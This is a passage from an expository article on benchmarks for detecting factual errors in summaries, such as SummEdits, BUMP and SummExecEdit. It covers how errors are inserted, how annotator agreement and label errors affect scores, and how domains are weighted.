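SummaC, which compares the sentences of a summary with those of the document, was almost perfect on the rule-made errors but not far above guessing on SummEdits. The score of QAFactEval, which uses questions and answers as FEQA does, also dropped sharply, though it was still the best specialised detector on SummEdits. GPT-4's score dropped much less.

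Differences between the texts could explain some of this drop, because FactCC edits single sentences from news articles, while SummEdits has longer summaries of very different documents. But QAFactEval reached only 74.6% on the news part of SummEdits, so unfamiliar subject matter can't explain all of it. Laban and colleagues suspected that the specialised detectors had overfitted to simple errors like FactCC's. A high score on rule-made errors was therefore a poor guide to how these detectors would handle errors from a language model, even though both kinds were inserted on purpose.

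### Showing GPT-4 the seed summary

In one extra test, the researchers added the seed summary to the end of the document before asking GPT-4 for its verdict. If the edited Eastmere summary gives the saving as £19,000, GPT-4 normally has to find the relevant passage in the article and check the number against it. When the seed summary is added, GPT-4 also has a nearly identical sentence that says £90,000, so the change is easy to see.

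This help raised GPT-4's score from 82.4% to 88.9%. With it, GPT-4 mostly had to decide whether a visible change affected the meaning, and it usually could. Much of SummEdits' difficulty therefore lies in matching each claim in a summary to the right part of the document without knowing which words to check. The result also suggests that the labels are fairly sound, because GPT-4 would be unlikely to agree with them so often if many were arbitrary.

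The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4 is 8% below human performance (82.4% against 90.9%). But the human figure comes from annotators who had seen the seed summary and had the edited words marked for them. GPT-4 had comparable help only in the extra test, where the gap was two points. A person given only the document and the edited summary might well score below 90.9%, but the study didn't measure this.

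### How newer models score

Salesforce, where the researchers worked, kept a table of results and last added to it in December 2023. GPT-4 was still first in that version, at 82.1%, followed by Google's Gemini Pro at 75.5% and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at 74.4%.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, a study of how language models grade texts with checklists, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a simple verdict on each of 146 summaries from the chat and meeting domains of SummEdits, half of them consistent. The model accepted 91.1% of the consistent summaries and caught 76.0% of the inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 83.6%. In 2023, GPT-4 had scored 82.9% on the chats and 80.4% on the meetings, while people had scored 89.4% and 90.7%.

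This gain is surprisingly small, given how much language models improved at most other tasks over those three years. But with only 73 summaries of each kind, chance alone could move the score by about six points in either direction, so Sonnet 5.5 could be clearly better than GPT-4 or no better at all. Sonnet is also not Anthropic's strongest model, and results might differ in the other eight domains.

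More detailed instructions didn't help. When Asgari and colleagues gave the model a checklist of ten questions and required a summary to pass all of them, it caught 83.6% of the inconsistent summaries but accepted only 76.7% of the consistent ones, and its balanced accuracy fell to about 80%. They also adjusted a checklist to fit some of the human labels, then asked another Claude model to review it for gaps and ambiguities. The reviewer made the checklist stricter. After two rounds of review, the share of consistent summaries that passed, in a set of 100 summaries, fell from 78.4% to 58.8%, and balanced accuracy fell from 80.0% to 72.3%.

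A model's score on SummEdits therefore depends partly on how strictly it reads a summary. The annotators allowed loose paraphrases such as "ponder" for "discuss", and a detector that rejects them loses points even if it interprets the document correctly. With the simple prompt, though, Sonnet 5.5 lost most of its points by accepting summaries that the annotators had labelled inconsistent, so strictness doesn't explain that result.

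Other recent papers use the SummEdits data for different tasks. The benchmark stores each seed with its edited copies, so a program can compare them to find which words changed. *PrefixNLI* does this to locate where an error begins, then tests whether detectors can detect it while the summary is still incomplete. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) has a language model correct the 819 news examples using web searches, and compares the results with the seeds. Laban and colleagues had proposed using their data both to locate and to correct errors. However, a label for the whole summary doesn't show which of several edits caused the error, so a program that marks every changed word as wrong will also mark some harmless ones.

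### The limits that the researchers state

Laban and colleagues wanted several models to write the edits, but most of those they tried rewrote the whole summary instead of changing a few words. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 could follow the instructions, and the team used only ChatGPT. They warn that this may favour detectors built on similar models. ChatGPT also wrote the seed summaries in five of the ten domains. The team found no difference in detector scores between these seeds and the others, which suggests that using ChatGPT for the seeds didn't skew the scores, but doesn't show whether the edits favour some models.

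*SummExecEdit* (2024), a successor covering the same ten domains, used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to write 2,121 inconsistent summaries. It took its 2,120 consistent summaries from SummEdits, so half of its examples still come from ChatGPT's edits.

SummEdits is also limited to English, and most of its documents have fewer than 2,000 words. It can't show how well a detector would find one wrong detail in the summary of a 200-page report, where matching claims to passages is presumably harder.

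The benchmark also doesn't measure how often summarisers make mistakes, because its share of inconsistent summaries, 63%, depends on what the team asked ChatGPT to write and which edits the annotators kept. The researchers suggest the data could be adapted to test summarisers with their earlier method, Near-Negative Distinction, which checks whether a model gives a correct text a higher probability than a similar text with an error.

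The first step of the protocol produced one direct measurement of natural errors, meaning errors that were not inserted on purpose. In the five domains where ChatGPT wrote the seed summaries, annotators found 17.8% of them inconsistent, and the protocol discarded these.

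## How can inserted errors be made harder to spot?

The simplest way is to insert fewer errors in each summary. In SummEdits, ChatGPT often made several changes to a summary. Laban and colleagues grouped the inconsistent summaries by how many of the four types of edit (entity change, antonym, invented fact and negation) they contained. Averaged over 13 detectors, balanced accuracy was 59.2% on summaries with one type and 74.1% on those with all four.

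| Detector | One type | Two types | Three types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 92.0 | 94.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 68.5 | 71.4 | 82.0 | 86.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 79.6 | 69.4 |
| QAFactEval | 59.4 | 63.7 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| SummaC | 58.2 | 56.3 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Average of 13 detectors | 59.2 | 62.5 | 69.2 | 74.1 |

### Why several errors are easier to catch than one

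A detector only has to detect one error to reject a summary. If it has a 40% chance of detecting each error, independent of the others, it flags 40% of summaries with one error, 64% with two and 87% with four. In practice the chances aren't fully independent, because a detector that misinterprets the document may miss every error in the summary.

According to one SummEdits news summary, European Commission staff must now delete TikTok from work devices and from personal devices that have work apps. In an edited copy, staff are "not required" to delete it from work devices but should still remove it from personal ones. A detector that misses the second change can still get the right answer from the first.

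The table understates the effect on the inconsistent summaries because half of balanced accuracy comes from the consistent summaries, which have no errors. If every column used the same consistent summaries, the average gain of 15 points comes entirely from the inconsistent ones, which means the detectors caught about 30 percentage points more of the summaries with four types of error than of those with one.

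Some of this gain may come from which types of error a summary contains, not how many. A summary with all four types must contain a negation, the type detectors catch most often, while many of the one-type summaries contain only an entity change. But negations may also look easy to catch partly because they often appear with other errors. The published averages can't separate these two effects.

Laban and colleagues suggest making a benchmark harder by using only one type of edit per summary. This alone would have made little difference for GPT-4, which scored 81.0% on summaries with one type of edit and 82.4% on SummEdits as a whole. The scores are close because most of the inconsistent summaries in SummEdits already have only one or two types of edit. To make the test much harder, the individual errors would also have to be subtler.

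### BUMP: one error, written by a person

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of 889 minimal pairs, each consisting of a reference summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article and a copy with one inserted error. Crowd workers wrote the errors by hand, changing the reference summary as little as they could.

For 693 of the pairs, the researchers told the worker which of seven types of error to insert. For the other 196, a separate group of workers could insert any error they liked, and the researchers assigned the types afterwards. An error can be in the action (predicate), in who or what is involved (entity), or in the time, duration or place (circumstance). Each of these can be intrinsic or extrinsic, which makes six types. The seventh, coreference, covers pronouns and similar words that refer to the wrong thing or to nothing.

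| Type | What it could look like in the Eastmere summary | Type required | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate, intrinsic | "has voted against closing the Harbour Street library" | 116 | 17 |
| Predicate, extrinsic | "has voted to sell the Harbour Street library" | 76 | 28 |
| Entity, intrinsic | "Ana Ruiz has voted to close the Harbour Street library" | 128 | 28 |
| Entity, extrinsic | "has voted to close the Harbour Street museum" | 115 | 62 |
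| Circumstance, intrinsic | "will save £90,000 by 1 June" | 82 | 22 |
| Circumstance, extrinsic | "on 1 July" | 78 | 33 |
| Coreference | "a move she expects will save £90,000 a year" | 98 | 1 |
| Other | | 0 | 5 |

The workers had to keep each summary grammatical, plausible and about as informative as before. Only 17 people passed the qualifying tests, nine for the first group and eight for the second. Some workers had to insert a given type of error. The researchers checked every edit and found that 16% didn't match the requested type. They kept those edits and corrected the labels.

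Many of these mismatches came from treating a quantity as a circumstance. For example, one worker changed the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million, which counts as an entity error under the scheme. Other workers were asked for an extrinsic error but used a word that appears in the article. In 18 cases a worker said the requested error was impossible, and the researchers wrote one themselves.

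People who were free to choose which kind of error to insert made extrinsic errors in 123 of 196 summaries and a coreference error in only one. A human editor's habits can therefore shape the mix of errors as much as a model's tendencies can.

Each BUMP edit cost $0.50, close to the cost of each finished SummEdits example, about $0.47. The $0.50 excludes the qualifying tests and the researchers' own checking, but it suggests that paying people to write errors doesn't have to be expensive.

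### Ranking a pair and separating the classes

Ma and colleagues evaluated 12 automatic measures in two ways. The first is the share of pairs in which the edited summary gets a lower score than its original. They call this consistency, but *pairwise accuracy* is clearer here because "consistent" already describes summaries. The second is ROC AUC, which compares every consistent summary with every inconsistent one, even when the two are about different articles. They use it to assess discriminability, meaning how well a measure separates the two kinds of summary.

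A detector can have high pairwise accuracy but a low ROC AUC. Suppose it gives four correct summaries scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and their edited copies 0.89, 0.69, 0.49 and 0.29. Every edited copy scores lower than its original, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the edited copy at 0.89 scores higher than three of the correct summaries. If each original is compared with all four edited copies, the detector ranks 10 of the 16 pairs correctly, so its ROC AUC is 0.625.

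Something similar happened with BARTScore, which uses a language model to calculate how probable a summary is given the article. The table gives both scores in per cent for some of the measures. *Q*² is another method based on questions and answers.

| Detector | Pairwise accuracy, type required | Pairwise accuracy, free choice | ROC AUC, type required | ROC AUC, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
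| BARTScore | 91.9 | 93.4 | 60.1 | 57.4 |
| DAE | 87.9 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 73.0 | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| *Q*² | 65.7 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 61.3 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 48.0 | 57.2 | 51.5 |

A summary's probability depends on its length, wording and subject as well as on whether it is correct. The first three hardly differ within a minimal pair, so BARTScore can usually rank the two versions correctly, but they differ a great deal between articles. In normal use a detector has one summary and no correct copy to compare it with, so ROC AUC is closer to the real task. Pairwise accuracy is more useful for testing whether a detector responds to a particular kind of error at all.

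Reference summaries that already contain errors also affect the measures differently. Ma and colleagues didn't remove them first. They point out that adding an error should still make such a summary worse, which is enough for a pairwise comparison. With ROC AUC, however, these references are wrongly labeled consistent.

Intrinsic errors were generally harder to detect than extrinsic ones. On the required types, QAFactEval's ROC AUC was 72.1% for intrinsic errors and 75.6% for extrinsic ones. This makes sense because an extrinsic error often introduces a word that appears nowhere in the document. "Museum" would stand out in the Eastmere summary, but the intrinsic error "Ana Ruiz has voted to close the Harbour Street library" uses names and actions from the article.

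The freely chosen errors could also be subtler than the required ones. One reference summary said that thieves had entered a building through its "communal elevator shaft". A worker who had to insert an extrinsic entity error changed the shaft to a staircase, and nine of the 12 measures gave the edited version a lower score. Another worker, who could choose freely, changed "communal" to "private", and only four measures gave that version a lower score. Catching this error requires inferring that an elevator used by several businesses isn't private. Ma and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference, but the difference is smaller on average. QAFactEval's overall ROC AUC was almost the same for both groups.

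### Was BUMP harder because of its errors?

Most ROC AUC scores fell between 50% and 70% on BUMP, compared with 70% to 84% on QAGS-C, an earlier set of labelled model summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Both sets have roughly equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent summaries. Ma and colleagues conclude that errors written by people are harder to detect than errors made by summarisers.

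The comparison supports a weaker conclusion because the summaries differ in more than their errors. BUMP's consistent summaries are human-written references, a kind that FactCC had often wrongly rejected in AdvFact. A detector that gives correct references low scores will have a low ROC AUC even if it detects the inserted errors. Model-written summaries can also contain several errors, while BUMP inserts only one per summary.

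The ranking of detectors also depended on the benchmark. On QAGS-C, SummaC came second of seven and QuestEval, a question-based method, came last. On BUMP, QuestEval usually ranked above SummaC.

Ma and colleagues also measured how likely a summariser would be to produce the edited summaries. They used a summariser based on BART and trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and compared the probability it assigned to each edited summary with that of its own summary of the same article. After adjusting for length, the edited summaries were usually less probable.

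This is evidence that the BUMP summaries differ from what that summariser would write, but it doesn't show that the errors cause the difference. The summariser used beam search, which searches for high-probability text, so its own summaries already had an advantage. A correct summary written by a journalist would probably also be less probable than the summariser's own. Isolating the effect of the errors would also require comparing the edited summaries with the unedited references.

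### SummExecEdit: small edits without the easy ones

SummExecEdit tried to get equally small edits from language models. The paper argued that many edits in SummEdits were trivial, which made the errors easy for language models to find, and that having people write better ones would be too expensive and hard to scale.

Their solution was to have the model pick a piece of text in the seed summary and give a replacement for it, instead of writing a whole new summary. A program then makes the substitution. This is called an *executable edit*. For the Eastmere summary, the model could pick "it expects will save" and give "it says has already saved" as the replacement. The rest of the summary can't change, whereas a model that rewrites the whole summary may also rephrase other parts of it.

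In a pilot, the builders compared executable edits with full rewrites. They counted the edits that were *controlled* (the model made only a small change), made the summary inconsistent, and were *complex* (not trivial to spot). With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 49% of executable edits met all three conditions, compared with 32% of full rewrites.

At those rates, 1,000 usable errors would take about 2,040 executable edits or 3,125 rewrites. Executable edits are more efficient, but about half of them are still unusable. The size of the advantage also depends on what the builders counted as complex, which is partly a matter of judgement.

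The final set of 2,121 inconsistent summaries excludes altered dates, altered numbers and antonym substitutions, because these were considered too easy to spot.

The builders also made the task harder by asking detectors to explain what was wrong. On a yes-or-no test, a detector can be right for the wrong reason. It might reject the edited Eastmere summary because it misread the date of the closure, and miss the false claim about savings. With an executable edit, the builders know which words changed and can check whether the explanation identifies the error.

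The best detector, Claude 3 Opus, scored 0.67 for detection and 0.73 for explanation, but only 0.49 for the two jointly. The joint score isn't comparable to GPT-4's balanced accuracy of 82.4% on SummEdits, because it requires a correct explanation as well as a correct verdict. Asking for an explanation can also make a test harder without changing the errors it contains.

### Telling a model to be subtle

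A simpler approach is to prompt a model for subtle errors. *PrefixNLI* asked for a "subtle and believable hallucination" to create training data. One version of the prompt told the model to infer something that sounds plausible and is hard to detect, but that the document doesn't state.

This request can easily go wrong, because some plausible inferences are correct. Given the Eastmere article, a model might add that library users will have to travel further. The article doesn't say so, but it says the nearest other library is four miles away. Some readers would accept the addition, and others would object that many users may live closer to the other library. The subtler an error is, the more likely people are to disagree about whether it is one.

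Gharsallah and colleagues compared errors written by a model with errors written by human experts in answers to questions. For each question, they wanted a correct paraphrase and four increasingly wrong versions of it. They prompted the model to replace a fact with something of the same kind, such as one gas or country with another, and to consider two or three alternatives before choosing. The experts did the same task by hand.

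Two evaluators then saw the model's version and the expert's version side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose the version that better fitted the intended level of error, or they accepted or rejected both. The test used 20 questions, with five pairs of answers for each. Without the correct paraphrases, where 95% of the results were ties, there were 80 pairs.

Of these, 82.5% were ties. On a scale where +1 favours the model and −1 favours the expert, the average was 0.125. The researchers had decided in advance to count the model as no worse than the experts if the lower limit of a 90% interval was above −0.1. The lower limit was 0.025, so the model met this criterion.

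The evaluators gave the same answer for 41 of the 80 pairs, compared with about 36 expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.113. In 32 of those 41 cases, both rated the two versions good. These results could mean that the versions were hard to tell apart, or that the evaluators applied different standards. The sample is also effectively smaller than 80 pairs, because the four wrong versions of an answer build on each other. Gharsallah and colleagues suggest using about 50 questions.

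The result gives some support for using a model instead of an expert to write errors of a chosen severity. It provides little evidence about whether the errors are realistic, because an expert's invented errors can be as artificial as a model's, and the evaluators judged how well each answer fitted the requested severity without comparing it with mistakes that models make while trying to answer correctly.

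### Hard is not the same as realistic

An inserted error is *hard* if detectors often miss it, and *realistic* if a summariser might have made it by accident. A set of errors is realistic if each error is realistic and each kind appears about as often as summarisers make it. Difficulty is not a measure of realism, because detectors may usually miss a rare or contrived error and easily catch a common one.

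Benchmark builders have good reasons to want hard errors. If every detector catches 98% of the errors in a test, the test can't show which detector is best, and the effort spent making easy errors is wasted. But when builders remove the easy errors, they deliberately change the mix of errors in the test, and a detector's score then depends on which ones they removed.

As an invented example, suppose that 40% of a summariser's errors are wrong numbers and dates. Detector A catches 90% of these and 50% of all other errors, while detector B catches 40% of these and 60% of the others. On the summariser's actual errors, A catches 66% and B catches 52%. If the builders remove number and date errors from the test, A drops to 50% and B rises to 60%. The new test therefore ranks B above A, although A catches more of the summariser's actual errors.

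SummExecEdit removed these kinds of error, but there are signs that they matter. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists shifted quantities and events in the wrong order among the subtle distortions that language models often introduce into summaries. It describes such errors as hard to detect reliably and contrasts them with swapped names and added negations, which detectors have become better at catching.

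This also suggests that errors of the same kind can be easy or hard to spot. If the Eastmere summary gives the annual saving as £19,000, a detector only has to find one figure in the article. If it says that the closure will save £900,000 over five years, the detector has to calculate that five times £90,000 is £450,000. Both errors are wrong numbers, so a rule that removes every changed number would remove the harder error along with the easier one.

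Builders can avoid some of this problem by keeping the easy errors and reporting a separate score for each kind, as BUMP does. Anyone who knows how often their own summariser makes each kind of error can then weight the scores by those frequencies, as in the calculation for detectors A and B. If the builders have removed all the wrong-number errors, the benchmark has no score for that kind.

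## How are the labels checked and the domains balanced?

The label on an edited summary can be wrong because the seed already contained an error or because the edit did not have the intended effect.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) points out both failures and argues that inserting errors gives benchmark builders less control over the labels than it seems to.

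### Errors already in the seed

Maynez and colleagues had annotators read the reference summaries of 500 XSum articles as well as summaries by four models. In 76.9% of the references, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported. The same was true of 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries from each model. Intrinsic errors, which misuse information from the article, appeared in 16.9% to 19.9% of the models' summaries but only 7.4% of the references. Even an intrinsic error can look harmless, such as when a journalist writes "President Obama" and the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without saying that he holds it.

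The team presumed that the references were true, but a perfect detector would accept only 23.1% of them as consistent with the articles. If a builder labeled them all consistent without checking, the detector's balanced accuracy would be (23.1% + 100%) / 2, or about 62%, even if it caught every inserted error.

XSum is an extreme case, but other references have errors too. HaluEval, a benchmark in which a language model wrote the false summaries, takes its correct ones from CNN and Daily Mail references. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge these summaries sentence by sentence. In 14% of the supposedly correct summaries, all five models rejected at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed 25 of these summaries and found that 24 of the 27 sentences rejected by all five models were unsupported. Some of HaluEval's errors were stray text from website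 menus.

If that rate holds for the rest, about one in eight of the summaries that HaluEval labels correct contains an error, not counting errors that any of the five models missed. The review page hid the models' verdicts, but the annotator judged only sentences that all five had rejected, which may have made a harsh verdict more likely.

Model-written seeds also need checking. In the five domains where ChatGPT wrote the seeds, annotators found 17.8% of them inconsistent. If Laban and colleagues had kept those seeds, and each seed had produced the same number of harmless edits, a perfect detector would have had a balanced accuracy of about 91% in those domains.

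Reading every seed reduces this problem, but people can still miss errors. Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators accept a summary when most of its sentences are right, even if the rules say that one error is enough to reject it. To test for this *averaging bias*, as they call it, they took both the minimum and the mean of the models' verdicts on individual sentences. If the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, where 0 means unsupported, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. The minimum matches the one-error rule, so human labels should correlate better with it than with the mean if people follow the rule and the models' verdicts are accurate enough.

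The labels correlated better with the mean for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. But one of the first two is HaluEval, where nobody had checked the references, so its result is poor evidence about human readers. The other mixes claims and answers from many sources. It split badly into sentences, and the annotator couldn't judge 54% of the pieces in a sample. In a further test on parts of sentences, using human labels for whole sentences, the mean did better in all ten comparisons, which makes the suspicion more plausible.

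SummEdits annotators judged each seed as a whole, so they could have overlooked a small error. They were less likely to miss one in the edits because the screen marked the changed words.

### How far annotators agree about the edits

To test whether labels depend on who gives them, a builder can have two people label the same edits separately and count how often they agree. Some of this agreement is due to chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it:

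κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Suppose two annotators label 20 edits of the Eastmere summary:

| | Second: consistent | Second: inconsistent | Second: borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: consistent | 7 | 0 | 1 |
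| First: inconsistent | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| First: borderline | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two annotators agree on 18 of the 20 edits, so *p*ₒ is 0.9. The first annotator used the three labels 8, 11 and 1 times, and the second used them 7, 12 and 1 times. Chance agreement is therefore (8 × 7 + 11 × 12 + 1 × 1) / 400 ≈ 0.47, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.81. If the builder removes the two edits that one annotator or the other called borderline, the annotators agree on all 18 that remain, and kappa rises to 1.

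In SummEdits, at least 20% of the examples in each domain have labels from more than one annotator. With borderline counted as a third label, agreement between annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 across the domains and averaged 0.82. After Laban and colleagues removed every example that any annotator had called borderline, the average rose to 0.92.

The agreement between SummEdits annotators is high for such work. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, two experts reached a kappa of only 0.49 when they labelled whole texts separately, and 0.85 after discussing their differences. Crowd workers in the same study reached 0.07. But the comparison with the experts favours SummEdits, because the experts saw only examples where language models' labels differed from the original.

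The kappa of 0.92 implies that each annotator mislabelled roughly 2% of the examples, assuming they made mistakes independently and equally often. With 37% of the summaries consistent, chance agreement is about 53%, so the annotators must have agreed on about 96% of the examples. SummEdits' human score of 90.9% seems too low for a 2% error rate, but it may include the borderline cases, since a kappa of 0.82 implies agreement of about 90%.

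The 2% estimate doesn't cover mistakes that the annotators share. If both work from a seed with an unnoticed error, they can agree about every edit to it and both be wrong. The estimate also applies only to examples that at least two people could have called borderline. For much of SummEdits only one person could do so, and a second reader might have found some of the remaining examples unclear.

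### Is it fair to remove the unclear cases?

As the 20 edits show, removing borderline cases can raise agreement even if the annotators get no better at labelling. One possible objection is that this removes the hardest part of the task, since summarisers write sentences that readers can interpret either way, and a detector in use has to handle them.

In SummEdits the loss is small, about 6% of the edits. It is also justified, because if two careful readers disagree about an example, a detector's score on it depends on whose label the builder kept. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of this in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks of factual support and put the 159 they considered ambiguous into a separate set, GrayFacts. They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. On the clear examples, OpenAI's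 o1 scored 85.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.2. On GrayFacts, o1 scored 9.4 and Llama scored 13.5.

These very low scores partly result from how the team chose the examples. An example could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of four other language models had disagreed with its label, and o1 probably gives many of the same answers as those models. Agreement between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the labels. The two models gave the same answer on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

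Removing unclear cases therefore makes sense when the purpose is to rank detectors, but some of them are ordinary. In some, a statement gives a person's full name where the document gives only part of it. In others, the statement rounds the document's 1000.3 to 1000. Builders who keep such cases in a separate set, as Seo and colleagues did, can still see how detectors handle them.

### Checking every edit or only a sample

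In SummEdits, a person read every edited summary. *SummExecEdit* relied on its pilot instead, in which two of the authors judged the edits. The published percentages imply these counts for executable edits:

| Editor | Controlled edits | Judged inconsistent | Not judged inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 125 | 117 | 8 (6.4%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 127 | 117 | 10 (7.9%) |

An edit failed if either annotator objected, so some of these 18 failures may be matters of opinion. Kappa for this question was 0.76 on 202 edits that both annotators judged.

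GPT-4 Turbo filtered the easy edits out of the final benchmark, but neither the paper nor its appendix describes a person checking the remaining 2,121 one by one. If these edits failed to create an error as often as those in the pilot, about 150 of the "inconsistent" labels are wrong. The pilot was small, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 100 to 230. The filter doesn't help with this because it was used to remove easy errors, not failed edits.

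Checking a sample of the labels is enough to estimate how many are wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. The detectors' answers can narrow the search. In *SummExecEdit*, more than 20 language models all accepted the same 60 summaries that were labeled inconsistent. The builders read these and found mainly unsupported additions, wrong inferences and subtle shifts in meaning. But an edit that failed to introduce an error would also end up in this group, since a good detector should accept the resulting summary.

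### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a detector is right about a share *a* of the examples and that a share *e* of the labels are wrong. It gets a point when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, because there are only two possible answers. If the label errors have nothing to do with the detector's mistakes, its measured accuracy is:

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

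If 6% of the labels are wrong, a detector with a true accuracy of 95% scores 89.6%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 85.2%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.4, but their order stays the same.

An experiment by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues can be used to test the formula. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains language models' answers to questions and reference documents for checking them. They collected several human labels for each answer, then deliberately introduced different kinds of wrong labels and scored the same detectors again. The table shows a language model's percentage accuracy with three kinds of prompt.

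| Labels used for scoring | Simple prompt | Prompt with examples | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74.9 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| 15% flipped at random | 66.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Formula, with *e* = 0.15 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 65.3 |
| 15% replaced by dissenting human labels | 70.7 | 68.4 | 67.0 |
| Labels from a language model | not tested | 93.0 | 91.3 |

When labels are flipped at random, the formula comes within about one point of the measured scores. Two other detectors lost more than it predicts, and one of them fell from 75.7% to 57.8%, compared with the formula's 68.0%. Both used thresholds chosen to maximise F1, so the wrong labels may also have changed the thresholds.

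Dissenting human labels did less harm than random ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that the dissenting labels mainly affect hard examples, where detectors already make mistakes in both directions. About a quarter of the labels from a language model were wrong, but they raised the detectors' scores by almost 20 points because the detectors tended to make the same mistakes as the model.

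When a language model inserts the errors and nobody checks the results, the benchmark may label a summary incorrect even though the edit left it correct. A detector built on a similar model may make the same mistake and get a point for it, so label errors can make a score too high as well as too low.

In *SummExecEdit*, the failed edits affect only the "inconsistent" labels. If 7% of those are wrong and all the "consistent" labels are correct, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of 96.5%. The best detector reached about 74%, so wrong labels can't explain most of its errors.

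### What audits of other benchmarks have found

Correcting real labels can change which detector comes first. Seo and colleagues had four language models judge all 1,749 examples, then had other models assess the reasoning behind any verdict that contradicted a label. This left 344 examples for the researchers to read. They found that 117 labels (6.7% of all examples) were wrong, 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous, and the models had made a mistake in the other 68. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second of nine to fifth after the corrections.

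Nahum and colleagues found label error rates of 6.2% to 21.2% in samples from four datasets. With corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model, fell from second place to eighth of nine. DeBERTa had trained on the original labels of other examples from the same datasets, so it may have learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

Whether an audit finds labels that are too lenient or too strict depends on which labels are checked. Laban and colleagues' check of AggreFact could find only errors that annotators had missed, whereas Seo and colleagues checked both consistent and inconsistent labels. Their sample of AggreFact's CNN and Daily Mail summaries began with 47 examples of each label. After the audit, 62 were judged consistent and 21 inconsistent, and the rest were ambiguous. At least 15 of the original "inconsistent" labels were therefore too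 strict.

Stricter annotation can also produce new disputes. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels of RAGTruth, a benchmark of errors in model-written text, with a revised set. The two sets differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked no error. About 18% of the newly marked passages state an inference as a fact, and a SummEdits annotator might have called some of these borderline.

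Seo, Nahum and their colleagues rechecked only examples where a model disagreed with the label, so any mistake that the models shared with the annotators remains. However, Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous examples to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered the data and balanced the labels first.

### The ten domains

Laban and colleagues aimed for variety as well as reliable labels. For each SummEdits domain, the table shows the size, the share of summaries that are consistent, the agreement after removing borderline cases, and the balanced accuracy of two detectors in 2023.

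| Domain | Summaries | Consistent (%) | Kappa | QAFactEval (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 819 | 39.2 | 0.91 | 74.6 | 83.3 |
| Podcasts | 500 | 32.6 | 0.91 | 64.0 | 83.3 |
| US bills | 853 | 42.3 | 0.90 | 54.4 | 71.1 |
| Chats | 664 | 36.4 | 0.90 | 66.3 | 82.9 |
| Shakespeare | 814 | 46.4 | 0.96 | 61.9 | 84.6 |
| Research abstracts | 466 | 31.1 | 0.93 | 67.5 | 82.4 |
| Meetings | 431 | 42.5 | 0.92 | 62.4 | 80.4 |
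| Company earnings calls | 668 | 38.0 | 0.96 | 72.9 | 88.0 |
| Sales emails | 613 | 29.2 | 0.87 | 64.2 | 80.1 |
| Sales calls | 520 | 33.3 | 0.93 | 68.5 | 87.6 |

The paper reports that all three specialised detectors did best on news because they were tuned mostly on news. Its results show QAFactEval and DAE doing best on news, but SummaC did slightly better on earnings calls (64.4%) than on news (62.1%). On a news-only benchmark, QAFactEval would still have scored nine points above its average over the ten domains.

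No model scored above 71.1% on US bills. The annotators agreed about as well on bills as on news, so unreliable labels are unlikely to be the cause. Showing GPT-4 the seed summary raised its score on bills to 85.5%, a larger gain than in any other domain, so GPT-4's main difficulty was probably finding the relevant part of the bill.

### Averaging the domains or pooling them

To get an overall score, Laban and colleagues score each domain separately and take the plain average, so every domain counts equally. Pooling all the examples into one score would give larger domains more weight. If a detector gets 90% on 900 news summaries and 60% on 100 summaries of bills, the plain average is 75% and the pooled accuracy is 87%. The pooled figure is more useful to someone whose own documents have the same mix, while the plain average is better for someone who cares equally about both kinds.

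Weighting the domains by size would hardly change SummEdits scores, because the domains are fairly similar in size. GPT-4's overall score would be 82.1% instead of 82.4%.

Pooling the domains can also give a program credit for merely recognising the kind of document. A program that calls every Shakespeare summary consistent and every sales email summary inconsistent, without reading any of them, has a balanced accuracy of 50% in each domain. If the builder pools the two domains, it scores about 59%, because Shakespeare has a much larger share of consistent summaries. Averaging the two domain scores keeps it at 50%.

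### Many examples from few documents

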